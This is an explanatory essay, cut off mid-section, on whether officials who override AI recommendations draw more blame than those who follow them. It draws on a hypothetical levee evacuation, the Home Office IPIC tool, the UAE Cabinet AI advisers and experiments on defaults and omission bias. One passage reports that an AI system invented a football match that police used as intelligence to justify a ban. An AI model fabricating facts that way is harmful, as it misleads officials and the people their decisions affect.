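# AI recommendations as defaults: blame and credit for officials who override them

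## AI recommendations to officials and what makes one a default

Governments use AI systems and simpler algorithms to advise the people who make public decisions, from immigration caseworkers to cabinet ministers. These officials can still decide otherwise. But once a recommendation is on file, an official who departs from it and turns out to be wrong may have to explain that choice. Researchers disagree about whether this prospect changes what officials do and whether officials are right to fear it.

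In a hypothetical case, a river is rising above a town, and the minister responsible for civil protection asks an AI adviser whether to evacuate. Using invented figures, the system might put the chance that the levee fails overnight at 1%. A failure would kill about 100 people if they were still at home, so staying would lead to one expected death. Moving the whole town in the dark, including its hospital and nursing homes, would lead to about two, so the system recommends against evacuating.

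Now suppose an engineer called the minister that afternoon to say that a work crew never finished repairing one stretch of the levee, and that the system didn't have this information. The minister puts the chance of failure at 5%. The expected number of deaths is now five if the town stays and two if it leaves, so the minister ought to evacuate. But there is a 95% chance that the levee holds anyway. The public would then see a dry town, two deaths on the road, and news reports that the system had recommended against evacuating. An override can therefore be right on the evidence and still look wrong afterward most of the time.

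| | The levee holds | The levee fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Minister follows the recommendation** | No deaths and no story | About 100 deaths. The minister can point to the recommendation; critics can point to the engineer's call |
| **Minister overrides it** | About two deaths in an evacuation that looks needless, ordered against advice | About two deaths, and about 100 people alive because the minister did not take the advice |

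The system in this example gave the minister both a prediction, which is an estimate of what will happen (the 1%), and a recommendation, which is an explicit statement of what to do ("Do not evacuate"). Getting from the prediction to the recommendation requires a judgment about which deaths to risk to avoid others, so a minister could accept the 1% and still reject the advice. Many tools that officials use, such as the risk scores some courts consult, only make predictions, so evidence about them applies only partly to recommendations.

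An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation, and it can be a decision to act or not to act. Here the minister overrides by acting, but if the system had recommended evacuation, the minister would override it by leaving everyone at home.

A default is the option that takes effect, or that people treat as normal, unless someone chooses otherwise. The default effect is people's tendency to choose an option more often because it is the default. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. It would lead people to blame a minister more for two deaths in an evacuation the minister ordered than for two deaths the minister failed to prevent. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad outcomes more weight than equally large good ones. It would lead voters to blame a minister more for 100 drownings than they would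 credit the minister for 100 rescues.

Political scientists use the term "blame avoidance" for choosing policies, procedures or words to limit blame if things go wrong. For example, a minister might order a second opinion mainly to have it on file. "Credit claiming" means acting to be seen as personally responsible for a good outcome, as when the minister appears on camera at the broken levee after the town has been safely evacuated.

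### How advice becomes the default

An AI recommendation is a default when it takes effect unless an official intervenes, or when an official must justify not following it. Otherwise it is only advice, as when a minister consults six people and treats the AI system's recommendation as a seventh opinion.

A recommendation is most clearly a default when a rule puts it into effect unless someone vetoes it. If the emergency agency stands down its buses at eight o'clock whenever the system recommends against evacuation, a minister stuck in a meeting at eight has followed the recommendation without deciding anything.

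Friction can make a recommendation work much like a default even when no rule puts it into effect automatically. The official has to choose either way, but rejecting the recommendation takes more work than accepting it because it requires a reason, a form, and perhaps a supervisor's signature. An official with forty cases to clear before going home therefore has an incentive to accept.

A default can also be purely social, when colleagues, journalists and the public come to regard following the system as what a sensible official does. The minister might face no veto deadline or extra paperwork and still be sure that the inquiry's first question will be about the recommendation. This kind of default is the hardest to observe from outside, since no manual records it. It's probably also the kind that matters most for blame, because blame comes from onlookers and depends on what they consider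 normal. Friction may help create it. If a form asks for a reason only when an official rejects the advice, rejection looks like the choice that needs defending.

### Friction in practice: the Home Office's IPIC tool

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool run by the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, shows the friction in detail. It sorts through the records of people subject to immigration control and recommends enforcement steps for officials to consider. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016. Topics in the tool's training manuals include preparing people for removal from the country, cases of people refused status under the scheme for EU citizens, and reporting conditions for people on immigration bail.

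The *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection and freedom-of-information regulator, reproduces the Home Office's own description of IPIC. Each "business rule" includes or excludes certain conditions to suggest the next immigration action. A member of staff then accepts the recommendation as appropriate or rejects it. The Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate actions and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. It also said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework systems. By this account, IPIC only identifies which case a caseworker should move along next and does not advise on whether to grant an application or bail.

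The Home Office also described the tool as "not trained", meaning that people wrote its rules without machine learning, so IPIC is AI only in a loose sense. This matters less for the question of defaults, because the caseworker still sees an explicit recommendation on a screen and must accept or reject it.

Most of what is known about how caseworkers reject recommendations comes from redacted manuals that Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. According to its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), caseworkers can accept a recommendation without explanation but must explain a rejection, which in removal cases means picking a reason from a drop-down menu. In the released manuals, the Home Office blacked out every option on that menu except "reason not listed". Caseworkers can also add a written explanation.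 After rejecting a recommendation, they must update other Home Office databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. Putting a case "on hold" also requires a reason from a menu, and one option is that the caseworker wants to escalate the case to a manager.

The time limits for changing a decision also differ. In removal cases, a caseworker has 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Caseworkers therefore have four times as long to change a decision not to proceed against someone as they have to change a decision to proceed.

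Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they reward rubber-stamping, particularly in a department with a backlog. In an earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, the group asked what would stop officials from approving recommendations when approval is so much less work.

That seems right about the direction of the push, but its strength is less certain. Picking a reason from a menu takes seconds, and the manuals give an innocent purpose for it, which is to help find faults in the rules and the data. If the Home Office is right that staff must enter accepted actions by hand, accepting takes some work too, though Privacy International describes acceptance as leading to the action. The best evidence that the design changes behaviour comes from the Home Office's own evaluation of the pilot, which, according to Privacy International, noted an "increased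 accepted rate" compared with earlier systems. But better recommendations would also raise that rate, and nobody has published anything that separates the two explanations. The evaluation also found that staff who had to give a reason chose "not listed", the least informative option, disproportionately often, and it proposed changing the list.

The record of a decision may affect blame more than the time the decision takes. Staff can look up a person in IPIC and see whether and when a colleague accepted or rejected the recommendation. Managers can run reports on activity over periods of up to six months. If a caseworker declines to pursue someone's removal and that person later commits a crime, the file will show the recommendation and its rejection. A good reason on the file could protect the caseworker, but "Reason not listed" could offer little protection.

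A companion tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, made disagreeing much harder. It advised on people whom the Home Office tracks by GPS as a condition of bail, and it could recommend either keeping the ankle tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, it could not recommend ending the tracking, and the review forms it generated had no standard text for that outcome. An official who wanted to end the tracking would have had to override the tool without a form for that decision. The Home Office says it dropped this tool in August 2023. Privacy International disputes that, citing a Home Office letter of May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in an individual case.

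Privacy International lodged its complaint about both tools with the ICO on 18 August 2025. Much of it concerns secrecy and the handling of sensitive data, but one claim directly concerns defaults. UK data protection law restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects, and the group argues that some decisions made with these tools may fall into that category because the human review is too superficial to be meaningful. If the regulator agreed, the law could disregard an official's formal power to reject a recommendation because of the friction involved in using it. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims and that the group wanted an enforcement notice to stop the processing.

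No ruling appears to be public. Privacy International's own case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, listed no outcome at the end of May 2026. In a 2024 notice, the ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was deciding only whether the Home Office could keep parts of some documents secret.

### Advice to a cabinet: the United Arab Emirates

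The United Arab Emirates has brought AI advice into its Cabinet, far above the level of caseworkers. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*, the system's stated aims were to support decisions, analyse them immediately and provide technical advice. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's web page *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the advisory membership in the present tense.

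In September 2026 the Cabinet launched a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item that comes before the Cabinet, including policies and draft laws. They also compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and present recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. The system is also meant to work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions and their implementation, so it might track the results when a minister departs from its advice.

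At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with support from the AI Advisor and "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The stated purpose was continuity and speed. The system could do anything from helping with drafting to issuing decisions unless a minister objects, and the published description is too short to tell which.

The launch announcement does not specify whether a minister who disagreed with the advice would have to give reasons or whether anyone would record the disagreement, and it mentions no minister who has departed from the advice. Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), a newspaper report on the launch, quotes members of a national experts programme who say the system will support ministers without taking over the human role in deciding. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, wants it to be accompanied by clear rules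 on transparency, verification and accountability. The report does not describe a procedure for disagreement either.

In December 2026 the UAE issued a federal decree-law on AI in government bodies. Al Amir reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that it allows AI systems to support analysis and formulate recommendations but prohibits them from exercising discretionary powers. It also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and leaves responsibility with the authority that held it before. This seems to prevent recommendations on discretionary decisions in federal bodies from taking effect on their own. The law doesn't obviously address friction or social expectation, and it can't determine whom the public will be angry with, or how angry they will be.

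People disagree about what the minister by the river should expect. Some think an official who overrides the system and fails will draw more blame than one who follows it and fails, so officials who fear blame will defer even when they have good reason not to. Others think following the system protects no one, because the public and the courts will hold the official responsible whatever the system recommended. Some also think overriding the system can benefit officials, because those who turn out to be right can claim credit that they could not have claimed by following it.

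## The case that overriding an AI recommendation draws extra blame

Harry Surden, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2019) that judges have an incentive not to override automated recommendations. Suppose a judge releases a defendant whom the court's software rated high risk, and the defendant goes on to commit a crime. The judge could face a backlash for overriding a seemingly precise score that is on the record. Adopting the recommendation is safer, since the judge can always cite the score as a reason. Surden considers this ethically troubling because scores can look more precise than they are, and because accountability can shift from judges to software and from the public sector to the private sector.

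The case involves two claims, that overriding the system adds blame when things go wrong and that following it takes some blame away. Either effect would produce an override penalty, which is the extra blame a person gets for a bad outcome after overriding a recommendation rather than following it. In this scenario, the comparison is with a judge who followed the system's advice to release a defendant, who then committed the same crime. Because the penalty is a difference in blame, it could be large even if the public were furious with both judges.

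The scenario suits the argument unusually well. If a judge jails someone who would have done no harm, nobody finds out, so a judge who fears headlines has a reason to detain people whatever the software recommends. Detaining someone against a recommendation to release is also an override, but nobody will find out even if it was a mistake. The incentive Surden describes is strongest where the public can see an override fail, as it can with an evacuation.

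This reasoning needs little psychology. Onlookers might simply conclude that the judge had a warning and ignored it. A longer argument draws on research about defaults and omissions to explain why overriding would look worse than following even when both were equally reasonable. Applied to the minister deciding whether to evacuate the town by the river, it goes like this:

1. The recommendation becomes the default. Once the system has recommended against evacuating, keeping people at home is what a sensible minister would normally do.
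2. Departing from the default looks like an act. A minister who keeps people at home has let things run their course, while a minister who evacuates has done something.
3. People blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions. Two deaths on the road count against the minister more than two drownings would.
4. Blame for a bad outcome weighs more than credit for an equally good one. A needless evacuation costs the minister more than a life-saving one would earn.
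5. So a cautious official defers, even with good reason to think the system is wrong. The minister leaves the town where it is, despite the engineer's call.

Two explanations for the extra blame make different predictions. If people blame officials for ignoring a warning, the blame should grow with the system's reputation for accuracy, and it shouldn't matter whether the official overrode the system by acting or by holding back. If omission bias is responsible, the blame should depend on whether people see the override as an act, which is hard to settle when the system recommends action and the official does nothing.

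Evidence from AI tools in use directly supports only the first part of the longer argument. IPIC caseworkers have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, so the tool's recommendations already work something like defaults. The claims about acts, omissions and credit come from research that did not involve AI, on subjects such as tennis players, runaway trains and drug approvals. The conclusion that officials defer is a prediction about behaviour that needs its own evidence.

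### Why defaults hold

On average, defaults have a substantial effect on what people choose. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 data sets covering 73,675 people. Each compared opt-out, where people got an option unless they refused it, with opt-in, where they had to ask for it. When the choice was yes or no, opt-out raised uptake by an average of about 27 percentage points. Across all data sets, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, about three times what another meta-analysis found for nudges toward healthy eating.

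The results varied widely, though. Forty-six of the data sets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no effect distinguishable from chance, and in two the default had the opposite effect. A ministry couldn't use the 27-point figure to predict how often its staff would accept a recommendation just because it was the default.

Researchers usually give three reasons why people stick with defaults. Switching away from one takes effort. People also read a default as an endorsement by whoever set it. Finally, a default provides a reference point, so people see the alternatives as gains and losses relative to it and feel the losses more strongly.

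All of these could apply to AI advice. IPIC's drop-down menu for rejections adds a little effort. An official might assume that the ministry wants people to follow the advice of a system it installed. And a minister who has just read "Do not evacuate" may start to judge evacuation by its disadvantages compared with staying.

To see which reasons mattered most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design involved effort, endorsement and a reference point. Defaults worked better where endorsement or the reference point played a larger part, but effort made no detectable difference. This weakens any case that rests on the effort of using drop-down menus. However, the ratings were rough, and the studies covered little of the real range in how hard defaults are to leave. Chile, for example, began requiring a notarised statement from people who did not want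 to be organ donors.

The decisions in this research, such as purchases, retirement savings and organ donation, are also far from an official's, and the people making them did not expect to explain themselves to an inquiry. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments, in which a default favouring the desired behaviour had a larger advantage when people decided quickly. When they took longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. Defaults may therefore matter more to a caseworker with forty files to clear than to a cabinet that spends a morning on a draft law. But even if the default does not sway the cabinet, ministers could worry that it will sway voters who judge the decision quickly.

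### From recommendation to default

In 2006 the psychologists McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein showed that people read defaults as recommendations. Participants who learned which default a policymaker had set for organ donation or a retirement plan inferred whether the policymaker personally favoured enrolling and thought others should enrol. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a successful replication with 602 Americans. It also added a condition with no default, and participants still inferred the policymaker's attitudes. Having no default seemed closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling.

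The argument about AI requires that people treat recommendations as defaults, which does not follow from their treating defaults as recommendations. A diner may take the set menu as the chef's suggestion yet feel no need to explain ignoring the waiter's tip about the fish.

The reverse inference still has some support. If people stick with defaults partly because they see them as endorsements, then an explicit recommendation should have some of the same influence without automatic enrolment. This would explain why officials follow advice, but it wouldn't show that onlookers see departing from advice as an act. A finding that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite comes closer to showing that. When researchers arbitrarily labelled one policy option the "status quo", the label made it more attractive, which suggests that words alone can create a reference point.

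The best support comes from research on what people regard as normal. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, review decades of work on action and inaction and argue that people see a change from a default as an action because it departs from a norm. That norm can come from a person's past behaviour, what others expect in the situation, or what people around them do. An AI recommendation could affect all three. If a minister has accepted the system's advice on the last thirty flood warnings, and ministers in neighbouring regions do the same, rejecting it the next time will look like a departure even though no rule makes acceptance automatic.

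Norms can also shift quickly. People usually expect someone to regret a bad outcome more when it results from action than from inaction. Feldman and colleagues describe experiments in which this pattern weakened, and sometimes reversed, when the decision followed an earlier loss, because people then expected the decision-maker to do something. So the situation can determine whether acting or not acting looks abnormal. This helps the argument, since an AI recommendation is part of the situation. But the engineer's phone call is too, and once the public learns that the minister knew about the unrepaired levee, staying put might look abnormal.

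This research makes it plausible that recommendations act as defaults, but it did not test recommendations. The inference is better supported where an institution has built the default into its procedures, as the Home Office did with its forms, than where a minister only hears advice.

### Why harmful acts draw more blame

Much of the later work on omission bias cites the experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In one of the stories used, John, an amateur tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a club final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins.

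The 57 students read the endings side by side, rated John's immorality in each and explained their ratings. Of these students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness lets an innocent driver take the blame for a crash, either by lying to the police or by telling them nothing. There, 68% judged silence less harshly than lying, and nobody judged it more harshly. Perceived causation seemed to explain much of this. In the tennis story, 26 of the students who judged silence less harshly gave clear answers about causation. Of those, 22 thought John played a greater part in causing the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, and said that this justified their ratings.

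People who act may also intend the harm more than people who stay silent, which would be a good reason to judge them more harshly. Spranca and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment by having Lendl order the dressing just as John was about to recommend it. Of the 33 participants who agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or stayed silent, 10 still considered the recommendation more immoral, and none considered the silence worse.

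John is a poor model for a minister, because he wants to do harm. A later experiment came closer by asking 48 people to rate medical decisions as if they were a doctor, a patient or a public health official. In one version, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage and the treatment had a 15% chance. The other version swapped the percentages. Across both versions, participants in the official's role rated doing nothing an average of 23 points higher than treating, on a scale from -100 to 100. The gap was 11 points for the doctor and 14 for the patient, though the differences between roles could be due to chance. One participant who preferred not treating even when that was riskier explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred".

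Most participants didn't go that far. When treatment was safer, they rated treating far above doing nothing, and they preferred the more harmful omission in only 13% of comparisons. Omission bias of this strength could change a close decision, but the minister's decision is not close, because after the engineer's call, staying carries two and a half times as many expected deaths as leaving. People who knew those odds would probably favour evacuation, but people who learn about the decision the next morning, when the town is dry and two residents are dead, may never think about the odds.

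These participants compared acts and omissions directly, and critics doubted that the bias would survive if each person saw only one or the other. This matters for officials because the public sees only the actual decision about an evacuation and has to imagine the alternative. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending per story. Those who read about a harmful act rated it 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations more immoral than others rated the matching omission. They also awarded the victim more compensation and saw the act as more intentional. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the act would judge more harshly than a random reader of the omission about 62% of the time.

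A meta-analysis by Yeung, Yay and Feldman also found strong effects, according to Feldman and colleagues. The same research group produced the replication, the review and the meta-analysis, so the three are not fully independent. Critics including the decision researchers Connolly and Reb have questioned whether findings from vaccination decisions, where much of this research began, show a general bias.

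The bias also appears when people punish each other with real money. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had people play a game in groups of five. In one version, a player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could then pay 40 units to press green buttons that undid the victim's loss. If nobody did, an uninvolved player could propose fines, which took effect if the victim agreed. Players tended to punish the person who pressed red more than those who failed to press green. This preference persisted when the researchers changed the game so that punishing omissions was the cheaper way to protect the group.

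But only a substantial minority of players preferred to punish those who acted. Many punished both those who acted and those who did nothing, especially if they thought it equally fair to punish either. Handfield and colleagues also discuss evidence that people are more willing to see an omission as a cause when it violates a norm. If Bob promised to water the plants and they die, people regard Bob's failure as the cause, although nobody else watered them either. A minister for civil protection has in effect promised to protect the whole town. Experiments on tennis rivals and anonymous players may therefore overstate how much an official can gain by doing nothing.

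### Credit for acts that turn out well

Omission bias doesn't by itself mean that officials who override the system should expect more blame than credit. If onlookers reacted more strongly to both the good and bad results of an act, these officials would get extra blame for failures and extra credit for successes, and the two might offset each other.

Spranca and colleagues tested this with a story about Sam, a mechanic who sees a train rolling toward some workers and can switch it to another track. Three men are on one track and two are on the other. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train toward the three men as worse than letting it roll toward them, and none ranked it as better. When the train ended up heading for the two men, ten participants thought better of Sam if he had switched it there than if he had left it there, and nine thought worse of him. Some objected that he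 was "playing God" whenever he touched the switch. Acting brought Sam more blame when it made things worse, but did not reliably bring him more credit when it made things better.

In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that participants always judged acts that led to the worse of two outcomes more harshly than omissions that did so, but that the gap shrank or reversed for the better outcome. If it reverses for officials, a successful override would earn more praise than success from following advice. The argument for deferring would then also need a negativity bias strong enough to outweigh that extra praise.

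### Choosing omissions to avoid punishment

Officials will defer out of fear only if they also anticipate how others will judge them. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) used a game to test whether people do this. One player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If time ran out, a computer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing. Letting the clock run out was therefore worse for both players than taking 90 cents.

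The share of takers who let the clock run out rose from 28% when nobody could punish them to 51% when a third player could fine them up to 30 cents. In a second experiment, which also offered an even split, the share rose from 21% to 49%.

The takers were right to expect leniency, which they got because they appeared not to have chosen. In the first experiment, third parties fined them an average of about 14 cents for letting the clock run out and 21 cents for taking 90 cents. In a follow-up, takers could get the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it. Few did, and third parties punished that choice more heavily than taking 90 cents.

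DeScioli and colleagues conclude that people use omissions strategically and that calling this a bias is misleading. A minister facing the eight o'clock bus deadline could do the same by arranging to be in a meeting when it passed.

The owners, who lost the money, were less forgiving and rated running out the clock as about as wrong as taking the 90 cents. If this carries over to government, a minister who leaves people at home could expect some understanding from distant voters but little from the families of those who drown.

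Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, studied a decision closer to government. They asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market, given its risks and benefits. People were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on the market and they felt accountable for the decision. Those facing a new drug with moderate or high risks were also especially likely to procrastinate or pass the decision to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more lives than it took.

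Tetlock and Boettger attribute this to loss aversion and blame avoidance, which reinforce each other when a change would impose losses on identifiable groups. An evacuation is similar. Everyone will know the names of the two people who died on the road, but if the levee fails, nobody will know which 100 or so residents the evacuation saved.

The drug study also complicates the prediction that a cautious official will defer. An official who fears blame could delay or pass the case upward instead of accepting the recommendation, and IPIC's "on hold" option lets caseworkers do both. Accountable participants in the study also reasoned about the risky new drugs in more complex ways. If accountability makes officials think longer, it could weaken the default's influence on them, given what *The Limits of Defaults* found about slower decisions.

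Neither experiment involved advice. In the drug study, the status quo was whatever the market already offered, so a regulator who followed an AI recommendation to approve a new drug would be changing the status quo. Fear of blame might therefore lead an accountable regulator to reject the recommendation.

### Experiments with machines

Cosmos' *Blaming the driver in a 'driverless' car* describes research on how people assign blame for crashes in which a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to override. When the driver had made the right decision and the other wrongly overrode it, people blamed whichever one had intervened. This is roughly what Surden would expect for a judge who overrides a correct recommendation. But when the driver made an error that the other failed to correct, people blamed the human much more than the machine, even when the machine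 was driving. An override penalty would require people to blame a human more for wrongly overriding than for failing to intervene, but the reported result compares humans with machines.

An official's situation is closer to receiving advice than to shared driving. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025), participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. When the decision-maker followed advice to behave generously, the average score was 35 for an AI adviser and 37.5 for a human one, so the decision-maker kept most of the responsibility, and slightly more after following an AI. When the decision-maker defied that advice, whether it came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference.

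That experiment suggests that defying an AI may be no worse than defying a person, although it was about selfishness, and an official who overrides a system is usually trying to get a decision right. The longer argument doesn't depend on the advice coming from an AI, because it would apply equally to a minister who overrode a hydrologist. If overriding an AI does draw more blame, the most likely reason is Surden's, that AI advice leaves a precise-looking number on file. A hydrologist might have told the minister that the levee would "probably be fine", which nobody could later quote as 1%. It is less clear whether the number would also protect a minister who followed it, and survey experiments on a case much like Surden's have found little sign that it would.

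## The case that following the AI gives no protection

Suppose the minister follows the system's advice not to evacuate, the levee fails, and about 100 people drown. On the opposing view, citing that advice at the inquiry will fail as a defence and may make things worse. The town has a minister as well as a flood model because somebody is supposed to weigh information the model lacks, such as an engineer's phone call. A minister who points to the system's advice comes close to admitting that nobody weighed that information.

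The argument from abdication holds that officials who follow the AI can be blamed for giving up their own judgment. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) offers a version of the ideal behind this argument, in which AI supports the moral agency of individual bureaucrats without taking it over, and every human who exercises that agency answers to elected officials. If the public holds anything like this view, it will fault an official who defers and fails for both the bad outcome and the failure to exercise judgment, but fault one who overrides and fails only for the outcome.

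A simpler argument is that people look for someone to hold responsible after a disaster, and a minister can resign or lose an election while software can't. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a paper on mock jurors, cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way excessive responsibility falls on the human operator nearest to an automated system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

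If the minister's career ends whether they follow the AI or override it, there is no override penalty, and the minister may as well evacuate. Neither argument implies that overriding is safe.

A recent British case shows how little protection relying on AI can give officials. West Midlands Police banned supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in November 2025. *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism* (Jacques, 2026) reports that the Chief Inspector of Constabulary concluded that the force had used false intelligence from AI to justify the ban. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that AI had invented a match between the club and West Ham, according to UnHerd (2026), whose commentator asked why such a large force had relied on AI for such a contentious decision. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford,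 who retired in January 2026.

The case is weak evidence about recommendations, though, because the AI supplied a false fact and nothing suggests that it advised a ban. The ban was also controversial, and as the policing lecturer John Fox notes, Guildford had twice denied that the force used AI. Any chief constable might have struggled to keep the job in those circumstances.

### A judge, an algorithm and a drunk driver

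Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested Surden's claim that following an algorithm takes blame away and overriding it adds blame. They designed their scenario without knowing of Surden's, but the two are very similar. In their scenario, a judge has to decide whether to imprison a repeat drunk driver or grant probation. The judge grants probation, and the driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash.

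Each respondent read one of seven versions. In the control version, the judge decided without advice. In the other six, the judge first received advice from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both. The advice was either to grant probation, which the judge followed, or to imprison the driver, which the judge rejected. The algorithm gave a recommendation, not just a risk score.

Respondents then rated how much they blamed each party, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal"). Ozer and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and reported differences as percentages of the scale's length, so a difference of 9% is about 0.8 points on the original scale.

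Study 1 combined two samples chosen to represent the US population. One had 923 people who passed attention checks in an online survey in June 2021, and the other had 1,842 people from a panel run by the National Opinion Research Center at the University of Chicago. Before analysing the data, Ozer and colleagues registered their prediction that following the algorithm would reduce blame compared with deciding alone and that disregarding it would increase blame.

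The first half of the prediction failed. Respondents blamed the judge about 9% more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6% more for overriding it. Overriding therefore drew about three points less blame than following on a 100-point scale, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Respondents did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both also made no detectable difference.

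All of these effects were small. Compared with the judge who decided alone, the differences in blame ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations. Even at the top of that range, if ratings follow a bell curve, a random respondent who read a version with advice would blame the judge more than one who read the control version only about 58% of the time. Advice had no detectable effect on whether respondents would vote for the judge, which may matter more to an elected official than a blame rating.

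In March 2022, Study 2 repeated the control version and the two algorithm-only versions with a third US sample of 1,423 people who passed an attention check. Participants again blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had received advice, whether or not the judge followed it. But the differences were smaller than in Study 1, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Two groups of critics

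The averages in Study 2 hid a disagreement among respondents. Ozer and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted seven kinds of experts. When the judge overrode the algorithm, those who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. When the judge followed it, the most trusting assigned about 17% less, though this difference could not be distinguished from chance. Trust in experts made almost no difference when the judge decided alone.

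The penalty Surden describes may exist for some people. But overriding drew more blame than deciding alone only among the minority of respondents with the highest trust in experts. Many of the others seem to have thought a judge was entitled to reject an expert system's advice.

Ozer and colleagues also looked for signs of the abdication charge by asking whose evaluation the judge's decision had reflected, the judge's or the adviser's, and whose it should have reflected. Respondents who read that the judge followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and people who said this blamed the judge more. The researchers estimated that this view accounted for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm. In written comments, respondents regularly stressed that judges should exercise their own judgment, and one wrote that "they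 hold the office".

The 66% is a share of a very small effect. The part that ran through perceived abdication was 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Respondents also answered these questions after learning that a pedestrian had died. Someone already angry with the judge might well say that the judge should have thought harder, in which case the blame led to the charge of abdication, not the reverse. Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis isn't very robust. The analysis makes abdication a plausible reason why following advice gives no protection, but the finding that it gives no protection rests on the simpler comparison of blame ratings.

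### How far the judge stands in for other officials

These studies are strong evidence against a large override penalty among ordinary Americans judging this kind of case, but they can't rule out a small one. A rough calculation from Study 1's sample and effect sizes suggests that it could have missed a penalty of one or two points out of 100 but would probably have detected a ten-point penalty.

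The comparison with a judge who decides alone is less reliable than the comparison between following and overriding. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that they worded the control version differently from the versions with advice, and that respondents might be sensitive to the framing. The two versions in which only the algorithm gave advice differed in little besides its recommendation and whether the judge agreed. The evidence for an override penalty comes from comparing those two versions, so the wording problem affects it less.

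Other limits matter more for the minister by the river. In every version, the judge's mistake was to release someone. Respondents never evaluated a judge who jailed a harmless driver after the algorithm advised release. They never evaluated a success either, so the studies don't show whether a judge who overrode the algorithm and turned out to be right would have earned credit. The vignettes also gave the judge no reason for disagreeing, whereas the minister has the engineer's call, which might make an override look far more sensible.

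The judge was also hypothetical, and nobody in the story was trying to get the judge removed. Respondents read about the recommendation once and then answered questions. In a real case, an election opponent could repeat for months that the judge ignored the software. If the penalty for an override depends on someone publicly criticizing it, a short vignette might miss that penalty.

Ozer and colleagues collected all their data before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In Study 1, respondents who trusted algorithms more tended to blame the judge less for following one, though the estimate just missed statistical significance. Following AI advice could therefore give more protection than these studies found if the public now trusts AI more than it did in 2021, or even less if trust has fallen. Repeating the experiment with a current AI system would be inexpensive and would do much to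 show whether the results still hold.

### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Officials may be less able to share blame with an AI system than with a colleague. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people, using stories about a two-member team that processes bank loans. One member is human, and the other is either an AI system or another employee. After a problem such as discrimination against applicants, an internal audit holds the team responsible without identifying which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members.

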